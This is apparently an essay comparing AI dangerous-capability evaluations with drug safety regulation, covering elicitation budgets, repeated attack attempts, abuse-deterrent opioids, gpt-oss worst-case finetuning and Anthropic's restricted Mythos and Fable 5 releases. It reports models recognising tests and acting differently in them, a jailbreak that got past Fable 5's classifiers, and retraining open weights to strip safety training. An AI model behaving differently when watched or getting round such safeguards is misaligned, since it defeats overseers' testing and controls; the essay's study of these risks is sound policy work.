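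A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, but it does not prove one, because the tester may have given the model poor tools or a bad prompt. McFadyen and colleagues used the same deliberately simple set-up for every model, and regard their results as a conservative estimate of what more tokens can achieve. So even with a flat curve, a negative result means only that the tester did not find the ability by this method.

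Positive results are much more reliable than negative ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This proves that the two newer models can break into this network, but it does not show what a member of the public could do with the released models, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it cannot break in, because it might have succeeded with a different set-up.

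Readers need to know the tester's method to judge a negative result, and published reports often leave it out. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that described tests on the five non-hacking benchmarks, including developers' own reports, and found that 42 gave no token limit. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that tested language models on practical tasks. Only about a fifth of the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. About half of the abstracts stated their conclusions as facts about "AI" rather than about the model tested. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. A claim that "AI cannot do" something may therefore be based on a test of a weak model with reasoning turned off.

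### Gains without retraining

Besides giving a model more tokens, a tester can use other elicitation techniques, such as having several copies of the model criticize each other's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research finding that such techniques can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would.

The figure probably comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviews techniques for improving a finished model. To compare gains on very different tests, the paper converts each gain into an equivalent increase in training compute. For example, if a model would need 5 times as much training compute to reach the same score without a technique, that technique is worth 5. Most of the techniques were worth more than 5, and some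 more than 20.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training.

These numbers are a rough guide at best. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many gains applied only to particular tasks. Learning to use a calculator, for example, does not make a model 20 times better at breaking into networks. The review covers models from 2023 and earlier, and some of its techniques, such as getting a model to reason step by step, are now built into models, so a tester today would not get the same gain from adding them. AISI's token results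 show that current models can still improve a lot after training, but the results do not measure that improvement in terms of training compute.

The low cost of extra training matters most after a model is released, because a group that could never afford to train a frontier model might easily afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and found that extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original amount and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a $50 million model, that is less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000.

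A developer's test before release covers only the techniques that its testers knew about and could afford. While the model is in use, other people invent better techniques and tokens get cheaper, so its dangerous abilities can grow even if the developer never changes it. By contrast, rofecoxib posed the same risk to the heart in 2004 as in 1999, although doctors knew more about that risk by 2004.

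Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level of ability. A developer that worried about a model completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones might add safeguards once a model completed 20. The right buffer size is hard to know, because it has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. With a hosted model, the developer can test again as techniques improve and tighten access if necessary. An open-weight model needs a larger buffer, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights after release.

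### Many attempts and one success

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a model to break into a practice network, and every attempt fails. By the rule of three, the success rate for this task and method is probably below 3/300, or 1%. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would have about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of failing all 300 attempts and so passing the test.

An attacker can keep trying. With 1,000 independent attempts at the same 0.5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 1,000 of them would cost only around $10,000.

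A drug that causes a serious reaction in one patient in 200 also has a rate of 0.5%, and a trial of 300 patients would miss the reaction just as often. If 1,000 people then take the drug, about five will have the reaction. Each patient's risk remains one in 200 however many others take it, and a regulator can weigh five reactions against the benefit to all 1,000, so the rate would be tolerable for some drugs. The attacker also expects about five successes from 1,000 attempts, but loses little from the failures and needs only one success, so the break-in is almost certain.

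Ruling out such an attack would take far more attempts than the attack itself. To keep the attacker's chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the success rate would have to be below about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would need nearly 60,000 failed attempts in a row to show that. At $10 each, this would cost close to $600,000 for a single task, and the argument would fail if any attempt succeeded. At any scale, testers need nearly 60 times as many attempts as the attacker they have in mind.

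The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others, which may not be true of real attacks. A model could average 0.5% by always breaking into one network in 200 and never into the others. An attacker who wanted to get into one of the other 199 would gain nothing from trying again. Repeated failures may also alert the people defending a real network, whereas The Last Ones had no active defenders.

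The attacker also has to recognize success. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The extra submissions raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and by about 9 points when they did not. A hacker gets this feedback without extra effort by seeing whether the stolen data arrives, but someone who asks a model for an untested medical treatment may have to wait months to learn whether the answer was good.

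More attempts cannot always make up for attempts that are too short. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so 1,000 runs of 10 million tokens might all have failed. On the mathematics benchmark, three of the newer models did better with one long run than with ten short ones with the same total budget. The rule of three doesn't apply to attempts longer than those the testers made, and an attacker can choose to make fewer, longer ones.

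### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often recognize that they are being tested, and sometimes act differently as a result. Anthropic looks for signs of this inside its models as well as in what they write. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for its Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing a test to nearly the American level within a few months.

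A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests checked how a model responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. Testers therefore cannot correct a model's score just by knowing that it suspects a test, because the effect depends on what the model takes the test to be about.

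This research is about propensity more than hacking skill, and it does not show that any model held back in AISI's exercises. But a model that did hold back would make a negative result even less reliable, and a bigger token budget might not fix that. In a drug trial, the molecule cannot suspect that it is being tested, and an identical-looking placebo keeps patients from knowing which group they are in. Testers have no equally simple way to hide a test from a model that reads every detail of the task.

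### Drug trials depend on effort too

Supporters of the drug analogy can reply that drug results also depend on how hard investigators look. The APPROVe trial of rofecoxib would have looked reassuring if it had ended at 18 months, and stopping a hacking run at 10 million tokens can similarly miss something that a longer run would find. Investigators also choose the dose, and giving a model more tokens is similar to giving patients a high dose, like the one in VIGOR.

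The reply is right about the quality of the search, but drug researchers are trying to estimate a definite quantity, the rate at which a drug causes harm at a given dose, over a given time and in a given group of patients. Better investigators estimate it more accurately. Once they have followed enough patients for long enough, extra effort makes the estimate more precise but does not make the drug more dangerous. They also know roughly which conditions of use to imitate, because doctors will prescribe the drug at certain doses to certain kinds of patient.

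A hacking test has no such natural stopping point. Whether the model breaks in depends partly on the tester's effort, and a more skilled or better-funded tester may succeed where another could not. The test has to imitate the most capable attacker who might use the model, and nobody knows how many tokens, tools or attempts that person will have. AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by raising the budget until a model stops solving harder tasks. Such a standard would make it harder for a developer to pass a test by barely trying, and would let readers compare results across developers. An attacker could still use a larger budget than the standard requires.

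## Abuse-deterrent opioids: drugs tested against deliberate tampering

Some medicines also have to withstand people who deliberately tamper with them. Opioids, painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone, relieve severe pain but also produce euphoria, and some people take them for that. Extended-release tablets are especially attractive to tamper with because each holds many hours' worth of the drug, which tampering can release at once. Drug companies have responded with abuse-deterrent tablets designed to resist tampering, and testers have to try to defeat these tablets to find out whether they work.

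The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), a non-binding guidance document for drug companies, explains how to test opioids against deliberate tampering. It defines abuse as intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, for a desirable psychological or physical effect. A tablet can count as abuse-deterrent if it meaningfully deters abuse, even if some abuse continues. This standard is modest because no technology had yet proved able to deter the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact tablets. The guidance describes four categories of study, three before the tablet goes on sale and one after.

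### Trying to defeat the tablet

Category 1 studies take place in a laboratory, without patients. Testers act as an abuser would, manipulating the tablet until its defenses fail. They try both simple and sophisticated methods and record how much effort each takes. The FDA suggests that companies may want to ask people who abuse prescription opioids how they would tamper with the tablet.

Testers also try the same methods on another product, because a tablet is abuse-deterrent only relative to something else. If a similar abuse-deterrent tablet is already on the market, testers should compare the new one with it, so the standard rises as tablets improve.

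Once a method has defeated the tablet, testers need not try more sophisticated ones, because the most useful result is the least effort that works. A success puts an upper limit on the effort an abuser would need, but a failure, like a failed hacking run, proves much less.

The FDA has since funded research on how to measure how difficult each manipulation is and how well it works, according to the agency's *FY2013-2017 Regulatory Science Report*. It needed these measures because a company that copies an abuse-deterrent tablet must show that its version is no easier to abuse than the original. Researchers at Purdue University recommended a standard set of manipulations for these comparisons.

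These studies measure how well a tablet resists tampering, since the opioid inside is already known to cause euphoria. The closest AI counterpart is therefore a test of safeguards, such as the filters that block requests for help with hacking. AISI's hacking tests instead measure the model's underlying ability to hack. But the tablet studies and AISI's tests both depend on a tester who is trying to succeed, which makes them more like each other than like an ordinary drug trial.

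### Volunteers who know the drug

Category 2 studies measure how much opioid reaches the blood. Volunteers take the tablet intact and also after it has been tampered with by the laboratory method expected to release the most drug. Healthy volunteers also take a second drug that blocks the opioid's effects. Researchers record the peak level and how quickly the blood reaches it, because a faster rise seems to make a drug more attractive to abusers.

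In Category 3 studies, recreational opioid users rate how much they like the drug. They must have experience with the route under study, such as snorting, and generally must not be dependent on opioids or in treatment. They must first show that they can tell the opioid from a placebo. Each volunteer then usually takes the tampered tablet, an ordinary opioid and a placebo on separate occasions, in random order and without knowing which is which. They rate each from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither liking nor disliking.

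The main analysis compares average peak scores. If C is the score for the ordinary opioid, T is the score for the tampered tablet, and 50 is neutral, researchers test whether C − T is greater than d × (C − 50). The fraction d is the share of the opioid's appeal that the tablet has to remove, and the company must choose it in advance. *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (Fields, 2017) gives results for a tablet of the opioid oxymorphone. Among 38 volunteers who snorted the drugs, pure oxymorphone scored 87.8 and the tampered tablet 70.3. The 17.5-point difference is about 46% of the pure drug's 37.8 points above neutral. The tampered tablet was much less appealing than the pure drug, but on average the volunteers still liked it.

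Injection is harder to study because a tablet made for swallowing may contain ingredients that are dangerous in the blood. Under the guidance, researchers should instead inject a specially made solution containing the amount of opioid that the laboratory recovered from the tablet. This protects the volunteers but prevents the study from detecting harm from the tablet's other ingredients.

Category 4 studies follow abuse, addiction, overdose and death after the tablet goes on sale. The FDA wants several such studies, with other opioids for comparison, because police action, new treatment programs or a change in the heroin supply could also change the figures. The agency sets no numerical threshold for a meaningful reduction. It expects abusers to adapt, and may require a company to change the tablet's label if they learn to overcome its defenses.

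### OxyContin: less snorting and injecting, but no clear fall in overdoses

OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's extended-release oxycodone, is the best-studied example. In August 2010 the company replaced the original tablet with a harder one that turns to gel when wet. According to *Protocol*, a published plan for a study of overdoses, in April 2013 the FDA let the company state on the label that the new tablet was expected to reduce abuse by snorting and injecting.

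The FDA also required four studies of what happened after the change, and in September 2020 it asked a panel of outside advisers to judge them. The Hospitalist (2020) summarized the results. In the most favorable study, which used 66,897 assessments of people being evaluated or treated for drug problems, recent snorting and injecting of OxyContin fell by up to 52% relative to other opioids. Poison centers received up to 28% fewer calls about intentional exposure to OxyContin, but the FDA's reviewers could not tell whether the new tablet was responsible. A study of people entering treatment found up to 27% less OxyContin abuse than expected from comparison drugs, which the reviewers considered mixed evidence. The last study compared insurance claims for 297,836 patients who received OxyContin and 659,673 who received another opioid, and found no evidence that the new tablet had changed the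 rate of overdoses.

The panel voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by routes other than swallowing. Only two members voted that it had reduced OxyContin abuse overall, and only one that it had reduced opioid overdoses. Even among those who voted yes on the first question, few thought the evidence was better than moderate. Around the time the new tablet arrived, the authorities were closing "pill mills" (clinics that prescribed opioids freely) and doctors were changing their prescribing habits.

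Some people may have changed how they took OxyContin. BloombergQuint's *Abuse-Deterrent OxyContin's Benefit Unclear Years After Approval* reported that FDA staff found a slight increase in abuse by swallowing. The tablet's design could do little to prevent this, since a person can still swallow several at once.

Others seem to have switched to different drugs. *Epidemiologic Assessments of Abuse-Deterrent Formulations*, a review of early studies, describes surveys by Cicero and colleagues of 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8% after the reformulation, while heroin use rose from about 10% to 20%. Heroin was cheap and easy to find in those years, so some of this rise might have happened anyway. Another study in the review, of 232,874 people, found heroin abuse was declining up to the end of 2011.

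A better comparison is between states, because the new tablet arrived everywhere at once but should have mattered most where OxyContin abuse had been most common. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, credit this method to an earlier study by Alpert, which found evidence of people moving to heroin. They also cite a study that found no significant effect on how many people started using heroin. Their own analysis found that drug arrests and vehicle thefts rose more in states with more OxyContin abuse before 2010. This is weak evidence about heroin use, because arrests also depend on policing, and Zhao and Sun tested enough outcomes that a chance finding was fairly likely.

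Some users probably switched to heroin, though it is unclear how many. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA's reviewers thought overdoses of other opioids might well have outweighed any benefit from the new tablet. A deterrent can therefore work as intended on one product without reducing total harm.

### Opana ER: from snorting to injecting

Opana ER was an extended-release form of oxymorphone made by Endo Pharmaceuticals. In December 2011 the FDA approved a new version designed to resist tampering, and Endo replaced the old tablets with it in early 2012. The FDA approved it as a painkiller but would not let Endo describe it as abuse-deterrent, because the data did not support that claim. Endo asked again in 2013, with early data from the market, and the FDA refused again.

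The study of snorting had been encouraging, but the laboratory evidence on injection was not. Fields's slides include a comparison from Endo's 2010 application, in which testers recovered 26% of the opioid from the new tablet in a form that could go into a syringe, and only 0.4% from the old one. This was a single set of conditions, and the old tablet might have done worse under others. In 2016, more than four years after the new tablet went on sale, the FDA's own laboratory used different methods and recovered as much as 79% of the opioid from it. The most Endo had recovered with a syringe was about 50%.

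People who abused Opana ER moved from snorting to injecting. In 2010 and 2011, poison centers recorded 290 calls about abuse of the drug, and 34% involved snorting or inhaling while 7% involved injecting. Between mid-2013 and mid-2016 they recorded 190 calls, and the shares were 21% and 28%. About a fifth of the calls did not mention a route. A separate study of people being assessed for drug problems found the same shift in Tennessee, where abuse was especially common, and outside it. The study did not find the shift for the comparison opioids.

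The new tablet was probably not the only cause of the increase in injecting. Injection of Opana ER was already rising before the change. Generic copies of the old version stayed on sale, and in later years people injected them at similar rates. This rough comparison suggests that some of the increase would have happened without the new tablet.

The first outbreak came within months. In August 2012 Tennessee's health department issued an alert about a blood disorder in which small clots form and red blood cells break apart. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* reports a strong association between the illness and injecting the new tablet, with an odds ratio of 35, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 312. As with thalidomide, the low background rate made the link easier to detect, since acquired TTP itself affects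 only about three people in a million each year. FDA scientists later injected guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients alone. This destroyed red blood cells and damaged the animals' kidneys, mainly because of the polymer that made the tablet hard to tamper with. A study that injected volunteers with a clean opioid solution, without the polymer, could not have found this harm.

A larger outbreak followed in Indiana, where in January 2015 health officials began investigating 11 cases of HIV in a rural county that normally had fewer than five a year. By 21 April there were 135 cases in a community of 4,200 people (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015, *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone*). All 108 patients who said they injected drugs named oxymorphone as their drug of choice, and people in the community often shared syringes. By November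 there were 181 cases. In guidance published in April 2015, the FDA warned that a tablet that deters only snorting could push people towards injecting, which spreads infections more easily.

In March 2017 an FDA panel voted 18 to 8 that the new tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. In June the agency asked Endo to stop selling it, the first time it had tried to remove an opioid from the market because of the consequences of abuse. The FDA (2017) cited the shift from snorting to injecting, the blood disorder and an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. Endo agreed in July, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*.

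The Indiana outbreak is weaker evidence against the new tablet than the FDA's statement implies. Conrad and colleagues found that people there most often injected 40 mg tablets that were not designed to resist tampering. Those may have been generic copies, which Endo's change did not affect. The Tennessee cases are stronger evidence, because the guinea pig experiments traced the damage to the new tablet's ingredients.

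### What AI testers could copy

The FDA's method assumes that the user wants to defeat the product, and a test of an AI model for dangerous capabilities has to assume the same. AI testers could also usefully follow the FDA in asking people with relevant experience how they would attack the product, and in trying the same attack on an existing product. For example, a safeguard that takes an expert three days to defeat is an improvement if the previous one took an hour.

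AI testers could also follow the FDA in reporting effort as well as success or failure, because officials most need to know how hard a safeguard is to break. A useful report would give the time, money, skill and tools used in the successful attempt that took the least effort, or in all the failed attempts if nothing worked. Opana ER also shows the value of having a second tester check the safeguard, preferably before release.

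Some details would have to remain secret. The FDA tells companies to describe laboratory methods only in general terms on a drug's label, so that the label does not show people how to abuse the drug, and Fields's slides replace the names of tools with letters. The FDA still receives the full data, so a company can keep a dangerous method from the public without asking the FDA to trust its summary.

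The history of both drugs also suggests that AI developers should expect displacement. If a hosted model refuses to help with hacking, a user may rephrase the request, go to another company or download an open-weight model. Testers have to assume that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The first developer might then see misuse of its own model fall by half while the number of break-ins stays the same. Similarly, snorting and injecting of OxyContin fell, but the insurance data showed no fall in overdoses. To judge whether a safeguard reduces harm, researchers would need to follow attackers across models, which is far harder than counting blocked requests on one.

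### Where opioid abuse differs from AI misuse

Opioid abuse mostly harms the person who takes the drug. The Indiana outbreak shows that it can harm others, but HIV still had to pass from person to person, largely through shared syringes. Someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital network could harm thousands of people who have never used the model.

Partial deterrence helps less when one person could cause a catastrophe than when each person can harm only themselves. Suppose 20 people each have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and a safeguard cuts that chance to 10%. If each can harm only themselves, the expected number of victims falls from four to two, which is a large benefit. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls only from about 99% to 88%, assuming their attempts are independent. The FDA can reasonably accept an opioid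 tablet that makes abuse less common, but a similar reduction might achieve little against the gravest AI risks.

Opioid abuse also needs a physical supply. A person who learns how to defeat a tablet's protection against tampering can tell others, but each of them still has to obtain tablets, and every dose uses some up. Regulators can limit prescriptions or, as with Opana ER, remove the product. A method of defeating an AI model's safeguards can spread just as easily, and one person can use it thousands of times at little cost. The developer can fix the weakness or close accounts only if it hosts the model.

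Opioid abuse also leaves records, because people who abuse opioids often need medical help and many of those who die appear in death records. Researchers could therefore study OxyContin using data from treatment centers, poison centers, insurance claims and death records. AI misuse has no equivalent set of records, and attackers have good reason to hide it. Even with ten years of data on OxyContin, the FDA's advisers could not agree on how large a reduction in abuse would count as meaningful.

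## gpt-oss and Claude Mythos Preview: release decisions made before any misuse

When an AI developer decides whether to release a model, outsiders have not yet had a chance to misuse it. OpenAI faced this decision with gpt-oss in August 2025, and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies tried to predict what attackers might do with their models. OpenAI let anyone download gpt-oss, while Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, to find and fix software flaws.

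### OpenAI's worst-case study

gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight models. The larger one is a file of about 65 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick, and it runs on a single data-center chip. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to ignore their safety training or to become better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. A test of the published version alone would therefore miss much of the risk.

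In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to find out how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model could become by training private copies of it towards dangerous ability in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

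They first compared the retrained copies with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. On four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On professional-level hacking exercises, it scored three percentage points below o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

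Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, though often by a small margin. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public, but that the added risk was small.

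This comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not retrain the rival models in the same way. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could get gpt-oss to do, since they used fairly simple tools and limited training data. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve three-quarters of them. They thought needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not a well-funded attacker privately searching public code for flaws.

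A more basic problem is that the added risk of a release depends on what other companies have already released. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and their scores strengthened the case that gpt-oss would add little. When the FDA compares a new abuse-deterrent tablet with existing ones, the standard rises as tablets improve. OpenAI's comparison has the opposite effect, because each capable open-weight model makes the next one easier to justify. If ten successive models each score three points higher than the last, no single release looks important, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

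### What outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. Among other changes, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

One of METR's concerns was that so much depended on a single test. According to METR (2025), o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. METR therefore asked for additional checks on that test and training more closely matched to it, and OpenAI provided both.

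METR also asked what results would have put gpt-oss in the High category. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. The reviewers could therefore examine how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not whether it had set the threshold sensibly. OpenAI also considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights, or what might happen if a better-funded biology company retrained the model heavily and published the result.

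### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote code to exploit them, without human help. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working tools and combine those tools into complete attacks.

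On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Its safety policy did not require the restriction, and Anthropic still rated catastrophic risks as low. The company said it wanted defenders to start securing important systems before other models with similar abilities became widely available. Logan Graham, the head of its red team, said the company had never formally planned a general release of this version, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

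Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. The company's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then announced places for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

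*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability justified the alarm. It combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measured how well models could exploit flaws. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Part of that lead came from the model's results on AISI's simulated network attacks.

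The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws was weaker. At 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But those organizations were spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Drug researchers have a similar problem when doctors start looking harder for a side effect, since a rise in recorded cases may come from the extra attention. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

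### Trial phases and restricted drugs

Anthropic expanded access in stages, from its own staff to about 50 organizations and then about 200, which resembles the phases of a drug trial. A company tries a drug on a few people before giving it to thousands, to limit how many people a serious harm affects. But trial patients also provide evidence about later patients, because the drug acts on their bodies in broadly similar ways. Anthropic chose its partners because they defend software, and they are much less likely to misuse a model than the general public. Their good behavior was therefore weak evidence about what would happen after a general release. The staged access did let the partners fix software flaws and report how useful the model was.

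Regulators permit some high-risk drugs only under special controls. Thalidomide returned in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors and pharmacies had to register before they could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Through Glasswing, Anthropic similarly gave a dangerous product to people with a good use for it, and required new partners to meet security standards before they got access.

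The thalidomide program guards mainly against accidents, and most patients have good reason to cooperate. Glasswing also has to guard against theft and deliberate misuse, and it leaves out many people who need protection. A person without leprosy loses nothing without access to thalidomide, but a company outside Glasswing has to defend itself without a tool that its attackers may soon have. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, and expected many rival developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

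### The release, withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

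Anthropic said that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company had wanted to safely make the model generally available "as soon as we could", and would improve the safeguards after launch.

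Fable 5 was on the market for three days. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

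The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

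On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* confirms that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Anthropic named the other models that it claimed could do the same, so outsiders who have the Amazon report can check the claim fairly easily. If the claim is right, the jailbreak exposed a gap in the safeguards but gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The government may still have worried that the same technique would make something worse possible.

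### Withdrawing a model

The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. After Merck withdrew rofecoxib, patients still had tablets at home. Fable 5's users had no copy of the model, because it ran on servers that Anthropic or its business partners controlled. Resellers could act quickly too. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that they could no longer reach the model through its service.

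OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss. It could stop offering the download, but everyone who already had the file could still use, copy and retrain it. Leftover tablets eventually run out or expire, whereas a model file can be used any number of times. If OpenAI later discovered that gpt-oss was more dangerous than it had believed, it would therefore be too late to prevent its use. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may one day reach the High threshold, and say that developers will then need new ways to release them safely.

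Withdrawing a hosted model also has limits. It does not undo an attack or delete attack code that users have already saved. It achieves little if users can switch to an equally capable model, as Anthropic said they could for the tasks in the Amazon report. It also works only while the developer controls the weights, so a thief who copied them could keep using the model.

### Should developers wait for evidence of harm?

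Drug regulators look for harms before approval, but they accept that some will appear only afterward. Supporters of a stricter approach to AI argue that accepting this risk is reasonable for most drugs but not for a model whose misuse could cause a catastrophe.

The argument depends on how much harm occurs before anyone reacts and how much continues afterwards. Suppose a regulator withdraws a product after k harmful events, r more occur despite the withdrawal, and each does harm L. The total harm is (k + r) × L. For a typical drug, L is an injury or death to one patient, and r is small because the supply runs out. Waiting can still do terrible harm if k is large, as it was with thalidomide. For a hosted model, r may also be small, but if L is a catastrophe, even one event is too many. For an open-weight model, r may also be large because nobody can withdraw the model.

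Biology fits this argument better than hacking. A single engineered outbreak could kill a vast number of people, and nobody could reverse it. Hacking more often causes many separate losses, and defenders can repair a flaw after the first attacks. There are exceptions. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on just one of the organizations in its second group could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people. But the strongest reason for restricting Mythos Preview was that a delay would let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. That reason holds only until comparable models become available elsewhere.

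It is hard to decide when a predicted catastrophe is likely enough to justify the cost of preventing it. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If releasing a model creates a one in 1,000 chance of such an attack, the expected loss is $1 billion. At one in 100,000, it is $10 million, which could easily be less than what users lose by waiting for the model. A trial of 3,000 patients can put an upper limit on a drug's risk. A developer cannot run a similar trial to find out which of these two probabilities is closer to the truth, and the probability may depend on a few people whom nobody has identified.

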